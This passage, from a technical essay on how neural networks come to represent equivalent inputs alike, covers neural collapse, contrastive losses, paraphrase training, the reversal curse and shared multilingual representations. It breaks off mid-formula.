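Merging also spares a network from learning the same thing repeatedly. The six moves of the chess example can occur in 18 legal orders, all leading to the same position. White's moves have three possible orders, because the c-pawn must move before the knight reaches c3, and Black's have six. A network that treats each order separately has to learn good replies 18 times, even for orders that are rare in recorded games.

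Developers typically train language models on each text only once or a few times, so most contexts in training are new to the network. A network that merges equivalent inputs can reuse what it learned from one order when it sees another, so it predicts better the first time it sees the new order. If the network has enough examples of every order, it can reach a low training loss without merging them.

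Some reuse starts with the vectors for single tokens. Wang proves that accurate prediction forces tokens with similar contexts to have similar vectors. Let $D$ be the squared distance between the vectors of two tokens, $H$ the Hellinger distance between the distributions of their contexts (zero if these are identical), $\epsilon$ the prediction error and $p_{\min}$ the frequency of the rarer token. Part of the result is the bound

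$$\sqrt{1 - e^{-cD}} \leq H + \sqrt{\epsilon / p_{\min}},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the model. If two words occur in exactly the same contexts and predictions are perfect, the right-hand side is zero, so the two vectors are equal. This would bring "sofa" and "couch" together as far as writers use them interchangeably, and with them any sentences that differ only in this word. For a rare synonym, $p_{\min}$ is small and the bound allows a large distance. The theorem is about token vectors, however, and gives no such guarantee for whole sentences with different structures.

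### The multitask, capacity and simplicity hypotheses

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why separately trained networks might become similar. With extra assumptions, each could also explain why a single network might represent equivalent inputs alike.

The multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, because each task adds a constraint. Next-token prediction counts as many tasks, since different texts require grammar, arithmetic and knowledge of facts. But a representation that keeps all inputs distinct can work for any number of tasks if the layers that use it are flexible enough. Extra tasks can require new distinctions, and they favour merging equivalent inputs only when those later layers are limited, so that one simple readout has to work for every form of the input.

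According to the capacity hypothesis, bigger models are more likely to converge to a shared representation, because a larger set of possible functions is more likely to contain the best one. But extra capacity can also make sharing unnecessary. Suppose a network has to store 1,000 facts, each of which appears in its training data in two languages. Storing them separately takes 2,000 entries, while sharing takes 1,000 plus some machinery for converting between the languages. With room for 1,500 entries, the network can learn everything only by sharing, which works if the conversion machinery fits in the remaining 500. With room for 500, it may be unable to build the conversion machinery. With room for 10,000, it can store the facts either way.

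Huh and colleagues recognise that networks can fit the same training data with different internal representations. Their simplicity bias hypothesis is meant to explain why networks might still arrive at similar ones. It holds that deep networks favour simple fits, and that bigger networks do so more strongly. They name weight decay and dropout as explicit sources of the bias, and cite work suggesting that deep networks favour simple solutions even without them.

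This produces merging only if the shared solution is the simpler one, which depends on how many cases there are and how hard the conversion is. With a few dozen openings, memorising a reply to each sequence of moves may be simpler than tracking the board, but with millions of games, tracking the board is probably simpler. Even then, gradient descent has to reach that solution from where it starts.

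### Neural collapse under class labels

The clearest case of strong merging comes from classification, where each input has one label. Papyan, Han and Donoho described it in 2020 and named it neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list its four properties, all concerning the last layer:

- The vectors of all examples in a class collapse to the class average.
- After subtracting the overall average, the class averages have equal lengths and are equally far apart. With $C$ classes, the cosine between any two is $-1/(C-1)$, so three classes form angles of 120 degrees.
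- The classifier's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as the class average.
- The classifier picks the class with the nearest average.

Neural collapse appears late in training, when the network already classifies every training example correctly and further training drives the loss towards zero. It also normally requires balanced classes, consistent labels and at most one more class than the vector has dimensions. The convexity argument above helps to explain the first property. If the vectors can move freely and only the label affects the loss, all examples with the same label have the same best position.

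Inputs merge when they share a label. A classifier that labels photographs "dog", "cat" or "car" would give nearly the same final vector to a sleeping dog and a barking dog, and would place dogs as far from cats as from cars. This is ideal for predicting the label, but it merges too much for almost any finer question.

In a language model, the classes are the possible next tokens, and none of the usual conditions holds. Wu and Papyan trained 230 transformers on short children's stories. The vocabulary had 29,233 tokens, far more than the vectors' 64 to 1,024 dimensions. Some tokens were far more common than others, and the same context could have different continuations. For example, over half the sequences began with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of these continued with a comma.

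The models showed partial collapse. Larger models and longer training brought contexts with the same next token closer together, relative to the distance between classes. Width had more effect than depth. Raising the weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.1 strengthened this clustering, which supports the idea that weight decay promotes merging. The class averages spread out more evenly, but they did not meet the requirement for full collapse that they line up with the classifier's weights.

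Models with more collapse also predicted new text better, but this could be an effect of their size. To check, Wu and Papyan compared 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the training data. Differences in within-class spread explained 19% of the variation in validation loss (p = 0.0485), which is weak evidence for a link independent of size. The evidence was much stronger for how evenly the class averages were spread, which explained 49% of the variation.

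Even full collapse of this kind would group contexts by the next word rather than by meaning. "The dog is asleep on the" and "She spilled coffee on the" can both precede "sofa", and two paraphrases can precede different words.

### Shared structure that appears and then fades

The problem is worse for long contexts because almost every one is unique. Each then appears in the training data with only one next token, so the data don't directly show which contexts share a next-token distribution. Language models still represent similarities in meaning, although neural collapse theory predicts that, with balanced labels of this kind, the final vectors will eventually reflect only the labels.

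Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tracked how this happens during training. In their simplest experiment, each of 800 inputs consisted of an identification number, a shade of colour and a variety of shape. Each of the eight labels combined a colour and a shape, such as "red circle". The labels did not indicate that "red circle" was closer to "red square" than to "blue star".

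The researchers compared the similarities between final vectors with two ideal patterns, one based on shared colours and shapes and the other only on labels. After 30 passes through the data, the largest model's vectors reflected shared attributes, and some models' correlation with the shared-attribute pattern was close to 1. By 10,000 passes, this pattern had weakened and the vectors were approaching the label-only pattern. In two more complex artificial languages, one with a tree-like grammar, the correlation with shared attributes also rose early and fell later. Shared structure could remain visible in the earlier layers.

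A simpler model from the same paper offers a possible explanation for the structure. It adds up one vector per input token, scales the sum to a fixed length and predicts the label. "Dark red" and "light red" occur with the same four labels, those for red circles, squares, triangles and stars. Early in training, gradient descent pulls both token vectors towards the average of the four label vectors, and therefore towards each other, even though no example states that both are shades of red. Once the model predicts most labels correctly, further reductions in loss come from pushing the labels apart.

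Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis also varied width and depth, which tests the capacity argument directly. The largest models reached the highest similarity to the shared-attribute pattern, so the merging did not depend on limited capacity. These models also moved furthest towards the label-only arrangement. In the tree-like language, networks with vectors of only 8 or 16 dimensions kept more of the shared structure at the end of training than wider ones did. These results suggest that capacity helps a network find common structure early in training and later lets it lose that structure.

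These networks saw the same examples thousands of times. A language model that sees most of its data once may finish training while the shared structure is still strong, or training may proceed differently with fresh data. The experiments don't rule out either possibility.

### Fractured representations

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that gradient descent tends to encode a single concept several times, in disconnected pieces. They call this a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" corresponds to under-merging, and "entangled" means that functions which should be independent interfere with each other.

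Kumar and colleagues' main experiment uses small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and output its colour, so running one on every pixel draws a picture. Users of the website Picbreeder had bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks behind them. One result was a nearly symmetrical skull. The researchers took the layout of the network that drew it, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

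The two networks produced effectively identical pictures. In a symmetrical picture, a pixel on the left and its mirror image on the right are equivalent inputs. The bred network represented them alike from its early layers on. In the trained network, the symmetry appeared only in the output and not in any of the 12 hidden layers. Changing single weights of the bred network could make the skull open its mouth or wink, while comparable changes to the trained one produced meaningless distortions.

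This result fits poorly with the simplicity hypothesis, because the layout could express a symmetrical solution, as the bred network showed, yet gradient descent found a messier one. But the experiment lacked most of the pressures towards merging. The network was trained on every pixel of a single picture, so there were no new inputs on which reuse could help. The comparison also doesn't isolate gradient descent as the cause. Earlier work found that the evolutionary algorithm, too, produced bloated networks when it was given a fixed target picture, so the fixed target may be the cause.

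The evidence from language models is less direct. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed all three when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace numbers at given positions in a list, but not words at given positions in a sentence. The second task also requires the model to break the sentence's grammar, so the failure may not mean that it has separate procedures for counting positions. Studies of models' internal computation provide stronger evidence. Some that Kumar and colleagues cite found language models doing arithmetic with collections of rules that each cover a limited range of numbers.

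Kumar and colleagues consider several replies to their argument. They tested whether the trained skull network would look orderly in different coordinates, but the disorder remained when they tried another set of axes and when they changed weights in random directions. They accept that more data could unify the pieces, as might have happened between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and mention grokking, in which a network suddenly generalises long after it has fitted its training data. They also allow that regularisation or a different architecture might help. They still worry about subjects with little data, where the network has few examples that could force the pieces together.

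Better answers alone cannot settle the dispute, since the skull network's representation was fractured even though its output was perfect. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the problem as a gap between observation and intervention, because two representations can agree on all observed data and still respond differently when something inside them changes. In the counting example, a researcher could take the vectors that carry the running total for pencils and patch them into a question about chickens. If the network uses one procedure for both, its answer should reflect the patched total.

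## Data augmentation and contrastive training

Data augmentation uses examples to specify which inputs are equivalent. A developer takes a photograph with the label "dog", adds a cropped or recoloured copy, and keeps the label. The network is now trained to give the same answer for both images, and its loss goes up if the answers differ. In the notation used earlier, adding an altered copy $t(x)$ of an image $x$ with the same label amounts to claiming that $\phi(x) = \phi(t(x))$.

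In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021) point out that developers choose the alterations using their own knowledge of the subject, which arguably makes augmentation a weak form of supervision. For photographs, the usual choices include random crops, flips, blurring and colour distortion. The original and altered images can be equivalent for one question but not for another. Recolouring a photograph doesn't change whether it shows a dog, but it does change the correct answer to "what colour is the sofa?"

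When training uses labels, augmentation constrains only the network's output. Contrastive learning constrains the representations directly and needs no labels. It trains the network to give paired inputs similar vectors and unpaired inputs dissimilar ones.

### The contrastive loss on one pair

Take one photograph and make two altered copies, $x$ and $x^+$. These form a positive pair. Then draw $M$ other images at random, $x_1^-, \dots, x_M^-$, as negatives. The network $f$ turns each into a vector of length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. The most common contrastive loss, InfoNCE, is for this pair

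$$\ell = -\log \frac{e^{f(x) \cdot f(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{f(x) \cdot f(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} e^{f(x) \cdot f(x_i^-)/\tau}}.$$

The fraction is the probability of correctly picking, from $M+1$ images, the one that comes from the same photograph as $x$. The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

Suppose $\tau = 0.5$, the positive has similarity 0.6 to $x$, and two negatives have similarities 0.4 and −0.2. The three exponentials are 3.32, 2.23 and 0.67, so the probabilities are 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11, and the loss is 0.63. The derivative of the loss with respect to each similarity is $-(1 - 0.53)/\tau \approx -0.93$ for the positive, and $0.36/\tau \approx 0.72$ and $0.11/\tau \approx 0.22$ for the negatives. Gradient descent therefore raises the positive's similarity and lowers the negatives' similarities, pushing more than three times as hard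 on the nearer negative. Because the negatives are random, one of them may be another picture of a sleeping dog, and the loss then separates two images that most people would want close together.

### Alignment, uniformity and collapse

Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, split this loss into two parts. They proved that as the number of negatives grows, the average loss minus $\log M$ approaches

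$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\, \mathbb{E}\big[f(x) \cdot f(x^+)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\, e^{f(x) \cdot f(x^-)/\tau}\Big].$$

The first term is lowest when both members of every positive pair have the same vector. Wang and Isola call this alignment, which here means closeness, not the shared directions tested by probe transfer. The second term is lowest when the vectors spread evenly over the unit sphere, if the network can achieve that. They call this uniformity.

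If training rewards only alignment, a network can score perfectly by giving every input the same vector. This failure is known as collapse. InfoNCE rules it out because a collapsed network gives all $M+1$ candidates the same probability, so its loss is $\log(M+1)$, the same as random guessing.

Wang and Isola trained 306 networks on STL-10, a collection of small photographs, with different weights on alignment and uniformity. When alignment had a much larger weight, the network mapped every image to the same point. The quality of the representations varied little as long as neither weight was more than about four times the other. They also continued training a network that had a poorly chosen temperature. Its classification improved when they optimised both properties and got worse when they optimised only one. The best network trained directly on the two properties reached 81.15% accuracy,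 compared with 80.46% for the best one trained on the contrastive loss alone.

Alignment and uniformity conflict on any finite dataset. Perfect alignment gives all the altered copies of a photograph the same vector, so 1,000 photographs produce at most 1,000 points, which can't cover a sphere evenly. Some later methods drop negative examples and prevent collapse in other ways. Barlow Twins, for example, penalises correlations between the entries of the vectors.

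### Inner products as pointwise mutual information

Huh and colleagues describe more precisely what an ideal contrastive learner finds. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a positive pair consists of items $a$ and $b$, which might be two views of one photograph or two words that occur near each other. The items in a negative pair are independent, so the pair has probability $P(a)P(b)$.

The derivation is easiest for a learner that sees one pair at a time and judges whether it is positive. Let $\pi$ be the share of pairs that are positive. The learner computes the score $g = f(a) \cdot f(b)$ and converts it to a probability $\sigma(g) = 1/(1 + e^{-g})$. The pair $(a,b)$ contributes

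$$-\pi P(a,b) \log \sigma(g) - (1-\pi) P(a)P(b) \log\big(1 - \sigma(g)\big)$$

to the expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma(g) = \frac{\pi P(a,b)}{\pi P(a,b) + (1-\pi) P(a)P(b)}.$$

Since $g = \log \frac{\sigma(g)}{1 - \sigma(g)}$, the best score is

$$f(a) \cdot f(b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)} + \log \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI, of the two items, which is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict and negative if less often. The second term is the same for all pairs. InfoNCE leads to the same result. It allows the constant to depend on $a$, but the constant must be the same for every item because $f(a) \cdot f(b)$ and the PMI don't change when $a$ and $b$ swap places. A temperature other than 1 only rescales the PMI.

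This solution is not always reachable. The inner products must be geometrically consistent with one another, and Huh and colleagues prove that they can be if, among other conditions, each item occurs with itself often enough. The vectors also need enough dimensions and, unlike Wang and Isola's, must be free to vary in length. No finite vectors can match the PMI of two items that never occur together, because it is minus infinity.

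### When two words get the same vector

The squared distance between two vectors is $f(a) \cdot f(a) + f(b) \cdot f(b) - 2 f(a) \cdot f(b)$. Substituting the PMI removes the constant and the frequencies of the single items:

$$\lVert f(a) - f(b) \rVert^2 = \log \frac{P(a,a)\,P(b,b)}{P(a,b)^2}.$$

These are the counts for 100 pairs of neighbouring words in a small invented corpus, where the row is the first word and the column the second.

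| | sofa | couch | cushion | therapist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **sofa** | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| **couch** | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| **cushion** | 6 | 6 | 12 | 2 |
| **therapist** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The rows for "sofa" and "couch" are identical. Their squared distance is $\log(8 \times 8 / 8^2) = 0$, so the two words have the same vector. The squared distance between "sofa" and "cushion" is $\log(8 \times 12 / 6^2) \approx 0.98$.

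Suppose writers mention a therapist's couch more often than a therapist's sofa, and usually use only one of the two words in a text.

| | sofa | couch | cushion | therapist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **sofa** | 9 | 7 | 6 | 2 |
| **couch** | 7 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| **cushion** | 6 | 4 | 12 | 2 |
| **therapist** | 2 | 4 | 2 | 20 |

The squared distance between "sofa" and "couch" is now $\log(81/49) \approx 0.50$. They are still each other's nearest neighbours, but the ideal learner gives them different representations, and "couch" is closer to "therapist" than "sofa" is.

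Two items that share neighbours may still not merge, because the distance between them also depends on how often they occur with each other. Writers who use "colour" rarely use "color" in the same text, so an ideal learner separates the two spellings even if all their other neighbours match. A network with few dimensions might merge them anyway.

Augmentation can remove this obstacle because it creates the co-occurrences. Suppose a program tints every photograph red as often as blue. The red and blue versions of a photograph then form positive pairs with the same images, including each other, at the same rates. Their profiles are identical, so the ideal learner gives them the same vector.

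### Recovering what augmentation leaves unchanged

Von Kügelgen and colleagues asked what else such a representation contains. They model an image as $x = F(c, s)$, where the content $c$ is everything that augmentation leaves unchanged, the style $s$ is everything it may change, and $F$ draws the image. An altered copy is $\tilde{x} = F(c, \tilde{s})$, with the same content and a new style. Their main theorem concerns a network $f$ that minimises

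$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f(x) - f(\tilde{x}) \rVert^2 - H\big(f(x)\big),$$

where the entropy $H$ is larger the more evenly the representations spread out. InfoNCE approaches an objective of this kind as the number of negatives grows. The theorem states that $f(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The content can then be calculated exactly from the representation, and two images with the same content have the same representation whatever their style.

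The proof rules out two kinds of error. If the representation depended on style at any point, it would also depend on style throughout a region around that point. Altered copies in that region would then have different vectors, which the first term penalises. If the representation lost part of the content, its vectors could not spread out as evenly as possible, which the second term penalises.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The drawing function must be smooth and invertible, so that each image determines its content and style. Content and style must vary continuously, with no impossible combinations, although von Kügelgen and colleagues believe their results hold more broadly. Augmentation must never change the content, and every style variable must have some chance of changing. The representation must have exactly as many dimensions as the content, and training must reach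 the lowest possible loss with unlimited data.

In simulations that met the conditions on how the data are generated, the learned representations predicted at least 98% of the variation in content. They predicted about 7% of the variation in style when all the variables were independent, 37% when the variables within content and within style depended on one another, and 80% when content also partly determined style. In that last case, style can be partly predicted from content alone, so the 80% is consistent with the theorem.

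Realistic images gave messier results. Von Kügelgen and colleagues rendered scenes containing one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, and trained a network on pairs of altered views. When the only alteration was small crops, the representation predicted the background's hue perfectly but the object no better than guessing. Two small crops of a scene may not both show the object, and background colour is often enough to match them. Adding colour distortion made background colour unreliable for matching. The representation then predicted the object perfectly, and its score for background hue fell from 1.00 to 0.02.

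### Rewriting facts

A paraphrase is the text counterpart of a recoloured photograph. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested how paraphrases affect the way a language model stores facts. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work, and wrote six-sentence biographies of them. They trained a small transformer from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on questions about the other half.

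With one biography per person and the facts always in the same order, the model could complete the biographies almost perfectly, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A larger model with 682 million weights, trained on the same biographies 1,350 times, did no better. Rewriting the biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
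| One wording, one order | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, one order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in random order | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to find out where the model stored the facts. In the model trained on single biographies, a probe placed before the first fact predicted the employer with about 2% accuracy, close to guessing. Accuracy stayed low until the word just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned to derive the employer from the preceding details, roughly "born on 2 October 1996, studied at MIT, so works at Meta". A question gives only the name, so the model doesn't have those details to work from. In the model trained on five shuffled rewrites of each biography, probes predicted all six facts almost perfectly before any of them appeared in the text.

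This resembles the separation of content from style. The link between a person and an employer stays the same across versions while wording and order vary, and training favours storing the employer with the name. When only some people had several biographies, accuracy rose for the others too. Another remedy is to mix questions about half the people into the original training, which gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half even with one biography per person.

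Developers now use rewriting to add knowledge to trained models. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) found that varied rephrasings helped models learn new facts while forgetting less of what they already knew, and that a model can write its own rephrasings. *SPA* (2026) expands a small collection of documents into a much larger synthetic one before further training. *KItCAT* (2026) tested an alternative that takes less compute, corrupting parts of the input text during next-token training. This beat ordinary training on average across four document collections, and combining it with paraphrases worked best. These results measure correct answers and don't show whether the models store the facts the way Allen-Zhu and Li's models did.

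### The reversal curse

Training on paraphrases helps only with the kinds of variation the paraphrases contain. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*". They used 30 facts with the name first and 30 others with the description first, each in 30 paraphrases that kept the same order. They then asked the model about each fact in both directions.

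| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

After training on sentences that put the name before the description, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one when asked about the description. Larger models and more data did not help, nor did adding other facts stated in both orders, which could have shown the model that the order is reversible. But language models can easily reverse a sentence in the prompt, so the failure concerns facts stored in the weights.

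The evidence from real facts is weaker. In 2023, GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. Berglund and colleagues did not know how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training data. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses Zipf's law, by which a few items are very common and most are rare, to explain why the problem persists even in very large training sets. A rare fact may never appear in the reverse order.

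*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) derives the reversal curse in a simplified transformer. One block of a weight matrix links names to descriptions, and a separate block links descriptions to names. Training only on name-to-description examples changes the first block and leaves the second at zero, so when the model is given a description, the correct name scores no higher than any other.

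A reversed sentence isn't always equivalent to the original. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) cautions that reversing a fact requires the appropriate inverse relation, because swapping only the two names can produce a claim that doesn't follow. For example, "Mary is Tom's mother" implies that Tom is Mary's child, not that Tom is Mary's mother.

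Where the reversal is valid, a different training objective can help. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model trained to fill in missing stretches of text, compared with 0% for Llama. Golovneva and colleagues greatly improved models' performance on reversal tasks by also training them on reversed text that kept names intact.

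Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined whether such fixes make a model represent the two directions alike. They trained models on many facts in both directions and on some test facts only forwards. Models trained on ordinary next-token prediction again scored near zero on reversed test facts. Models trained to fill in blanked-out words did better. On invented celebrities, BERT, which reads text in both directions, reached 86.4%. Gemma 3, which reads left to right, reached 45.0% when each full sentence followed a copy of itself with blanks. Accuracy fell to zero if the blanks never covered the name that the reversed question asks for. The models therefore still needed practice at predicting that name from the rest of the fact.

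The networks' internal vector for a reversed fact was far from the vector for the original. Some distance is unavoidable, because Coda-Forno and colleagues measured the vectors where the network was about to produce different names. They also trained a linear probe on the differences between vectors to test whether facts differed from their reverses in a consistent way. In Gemma, the probe could not distinguish a fact and its reverse from two unrelated facts, and in BERT it mostly could not distinguish them from two facts about the same subject. The researchers conclude that both models probably store each direction of a fact as a separate entry, although a linear probe could miss a more complicated link between the two.

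## A sentence and its translation inside multilingual models

Multilingual language models learn mostly from separate texts in each language, but a sentence and its translation usually have similar representations partway through the network. Many researchers describe three stages. The early layers convert the words of one language into a representation of their meaning, the middle layers process that meaning in a form largely common to all languages, and the late layers turn the result into words of the output language. On this account, the representations of "The dog is asleep on the sofa" and "Le chien dort sur le canapé" start far apart, become similar in the middle layers, and separate again before the model predicts the next word.

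### Similarity from layer to layer

*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) calls the shared middle region a semantic hub, after a theory that one area of the human brain combines information from all the senses. Wu, Yu and colleagues took 5,260 English sentences with professional Chinese translations and computed, at each layer, the cosine similarity between the last-token vectors of a sentence and its translation. They then subtracted the average similarity of non-matching pairs. Matching pairs were more similar than non-matching ones, most clearly in the middle layers. This was true of Llama-2 and Llama-3, which were trained mainly on English, of Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, and of BLOOM, whose training data has no dominant language.

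Wu and colleagues compared English sentences with a formal notation for who did what to whom. Random non-matching sentences are an easy baseline, so the researchers also swapped two names in the notation, which keeps the same words but describes a different event. Sentences were still closer to the correct notation than to the swapped one, but in BLOOM the result was not much better than chance. The similarity between translations in BLOOM may therefore reflect shared topics and words more than exact meaning.

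Other studies found the same rise and fall. In *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, Tezuka and Inoue (2025) found that mutual nearest-neighbour scores between English and four other languages peaked in the middle layers. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) compared English, French and Chinese versions of *The Little Prince* in multilingual BERT, an older model trained on about 100 languages. Similarity increased up to layer eight and then declined. They compared these vectors directly, whereas vectors from separate BERT models, each trained on one language, had to be rotated first. Training one network on several languages therefore seems to partly align their coordinates as well as make their geometry similar. The next section describes a theory that could explain the peak in the middle layers.

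The early layers are harder to characterise. Two studies examined them with sparse autoencoders, small extra networks that rewrite each vector as a sum of a few patterns, called features, from a large learned collection. *Disentangling and Steering Multilingual Representations* found that features common to several languages dominate the early layers of Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 1B, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found only 540 language-specific features out of two million, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features active in at least nine of the study's languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. These counts don't measure how far apart two languages' vectors are, because a few strong language-specific features can keep the vectors far apart even if the languages share most of their features.

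### English or a language-neutral space

The middle layers can look surprisingly English. A technique called the logit lens applies the network's final output step to a vector from an intermediate layer, as though the network ended there. This gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

Wu and colleagues applied the logit lens to Llama-3 as it processed 1,000 passages of Chinese text. For each passage, they compared the probability of the next Chinese token with that of its English translation. In the early layers, neither token's probability was above chance. From layer 17 until layer 31, almost the end of the network, the English token was substantially more probable than the Chinese one. In Baichuan-2, English text produced intermediate vectors closer to Chinese tokens than to English ones. This could mean that each model translates its input into its main language and processes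 it in that language.

But the logit lens can only score a vector against tokens, and every word token belongs to some language. Suppose a network's vectors have two coordinates, one for largeness and one for language, with positive values for English and negative values for French. The output weights are $(1, 1)$ for "large" and $(0.8, -1)$ for "grand". The middle-layer vector $(2, 0)$ contains no information about language, yet the logit lens gives "large" a score of 2.0 and "grand" a score of 1.6, because "large" has a slightly higher weight on largeness. If a later layer adds $(0, -1)$, the scores become 1.0 and 2.6, and the network outputs "grand".

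BLOOM provides evidence for this second reading. The logit lens showed no dominant language in its middle layers, where the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Translations still had similar vectors, so a network can apparently have a shared space that doesn't correspond to any particular language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* likewise found shared circuits in models trained without English or any dominant language. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B and Aya share features for grammatical concepts across very different languages, and suggests that the models may connect languages through concepts rather than English words.

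English can still have a special role in how a network uses these concepts. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features for largeness that respond in many languages. These features often promote the English word "large" directly, while output in other languages depends more on additional features that select a word in that language. The researchers conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output. This is consistent with the logit lens results and doesn't require the model to translate everything into English first.

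### Moving meaning between languages

To test whether later layers use the common representation, Wu and colleagues took the difference between Llama-3's middle-layer vectors for the English words "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model continued 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese texts. This steered the sentiment of the continuations about as effectively as using Spanish or Chinese words, with little loss of fluency or relevance. Sentiment is a broad property, so the result does not show that more specific concepts carry over between languages.

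Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to test particular concepts in Llama 2 7B. Each prompt contained five examples of word translation followed by a new word, such as German for "book", to be translated into Italian, or French for "lemon", to be translated into Chinese. They copied the last-token vector from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

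| Layer of the copied vector | Most probable output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Across 200 such pairs of prompts, a vector from layers 12 to 16 changed the language of the answer but not the concept. At the last position, the network apparently determines the output language first and the concept a few layers later.

Two explanations remained. The network could represent concepts independently of language, or it could have separate translation procedures for each pair of languages. If the vector for concept $C$ in language $\ell$ is a sum of two parts, $z_C + z_\ell$, then averaging it over $k$ languages gives

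$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} (z_C + z_{\ell_i}) = z_C + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\ell_i}.$$

Averaging preserves the concept and blurs the language-specific parts together. If concept and language were inseparable, the average would be a mixture that no translation procedure could use.

Dumas and colleagues averaged the vectors for "book" over five prompts with different input and output languages. They inserted the average at the position of the French word for "lemon", in the starting layer and every layer above it. For starting layers 0 to 15, Llama 2 gave the Chinese word for "book" a high probability, though no source prompt had Chinese as its output language. The averaged vector worked better than a vector from a single prompt. Averaging over prompts that all used the same two languages did not help, so the gain did not come simply from averaging out noise. Several other models,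 including Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, gave the same result.

However, part of this gain comes from choosing the intended meaning of a word rather than from translating it better. Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Meanings Meet*, applied the method to EuroLLM-1.7B, a model that learned mainly from European languages, and checked the answers by hand. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado", and without patching, the model sometimes translated it as "avocado". Patching in a vector averaged over other languages shifted the answer to "attorney", since few languages use one word for both. Patching also stopped the model from copying the French "tour" into English unchanged when the expected answer was "tower". The evidence for shared concepts still holds, because the averaged vector has to work in the output language.

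The Transformer Circuits Thread study traced a whole computation. It used prompts in English, French and Chinese that ask for the opposite of "small", and changed three parts of the computation separately:

- Replacing the features for antonyms with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, produced a synonym in the language of each prompt.
- Replacing the features for smallness with features for heat, also from English, produced the opposite of "hot" in each language.
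- Replacing the features that detect the language changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

The second replacement is close to the "froid" test described earlier. The first, however, worked only with features set to six times their normal strength, which suggests that the researchers had identified only part of the mechanism. The overlap between languages was also incomplete. Of 27 features the researchers classed as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three simplified circuits.

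To see how general the sharing is, the researchers recorded which features were active in paragraphs on many topics and in their French and Chinese translations. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active in two versions of a paragraph, the overlap is

$$\frac{\lvert A \cap B \rvert}{\lvert A \cup B \rvert}.$$

Anthropic compared the overlap in features between a paragraph and its translation with the overlap for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features were highly language-specific at the beginning and end of the network and more general in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, which do not share an alphabet. Anthropic reports that the proportion of shared features in Haiku was more than twice that in the smaller model. Two models are too few to establish a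 trend, but *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual*, by Inaba, Kamoda and colleagues, also found a stronger bilingual tendency in larger models.

### Neurons that move vectors in and out

Tezuka and Inoue propose that particular neurons carry vectors into the shared space and out of it again. A feed-forward step can be written as

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, v_i,$$

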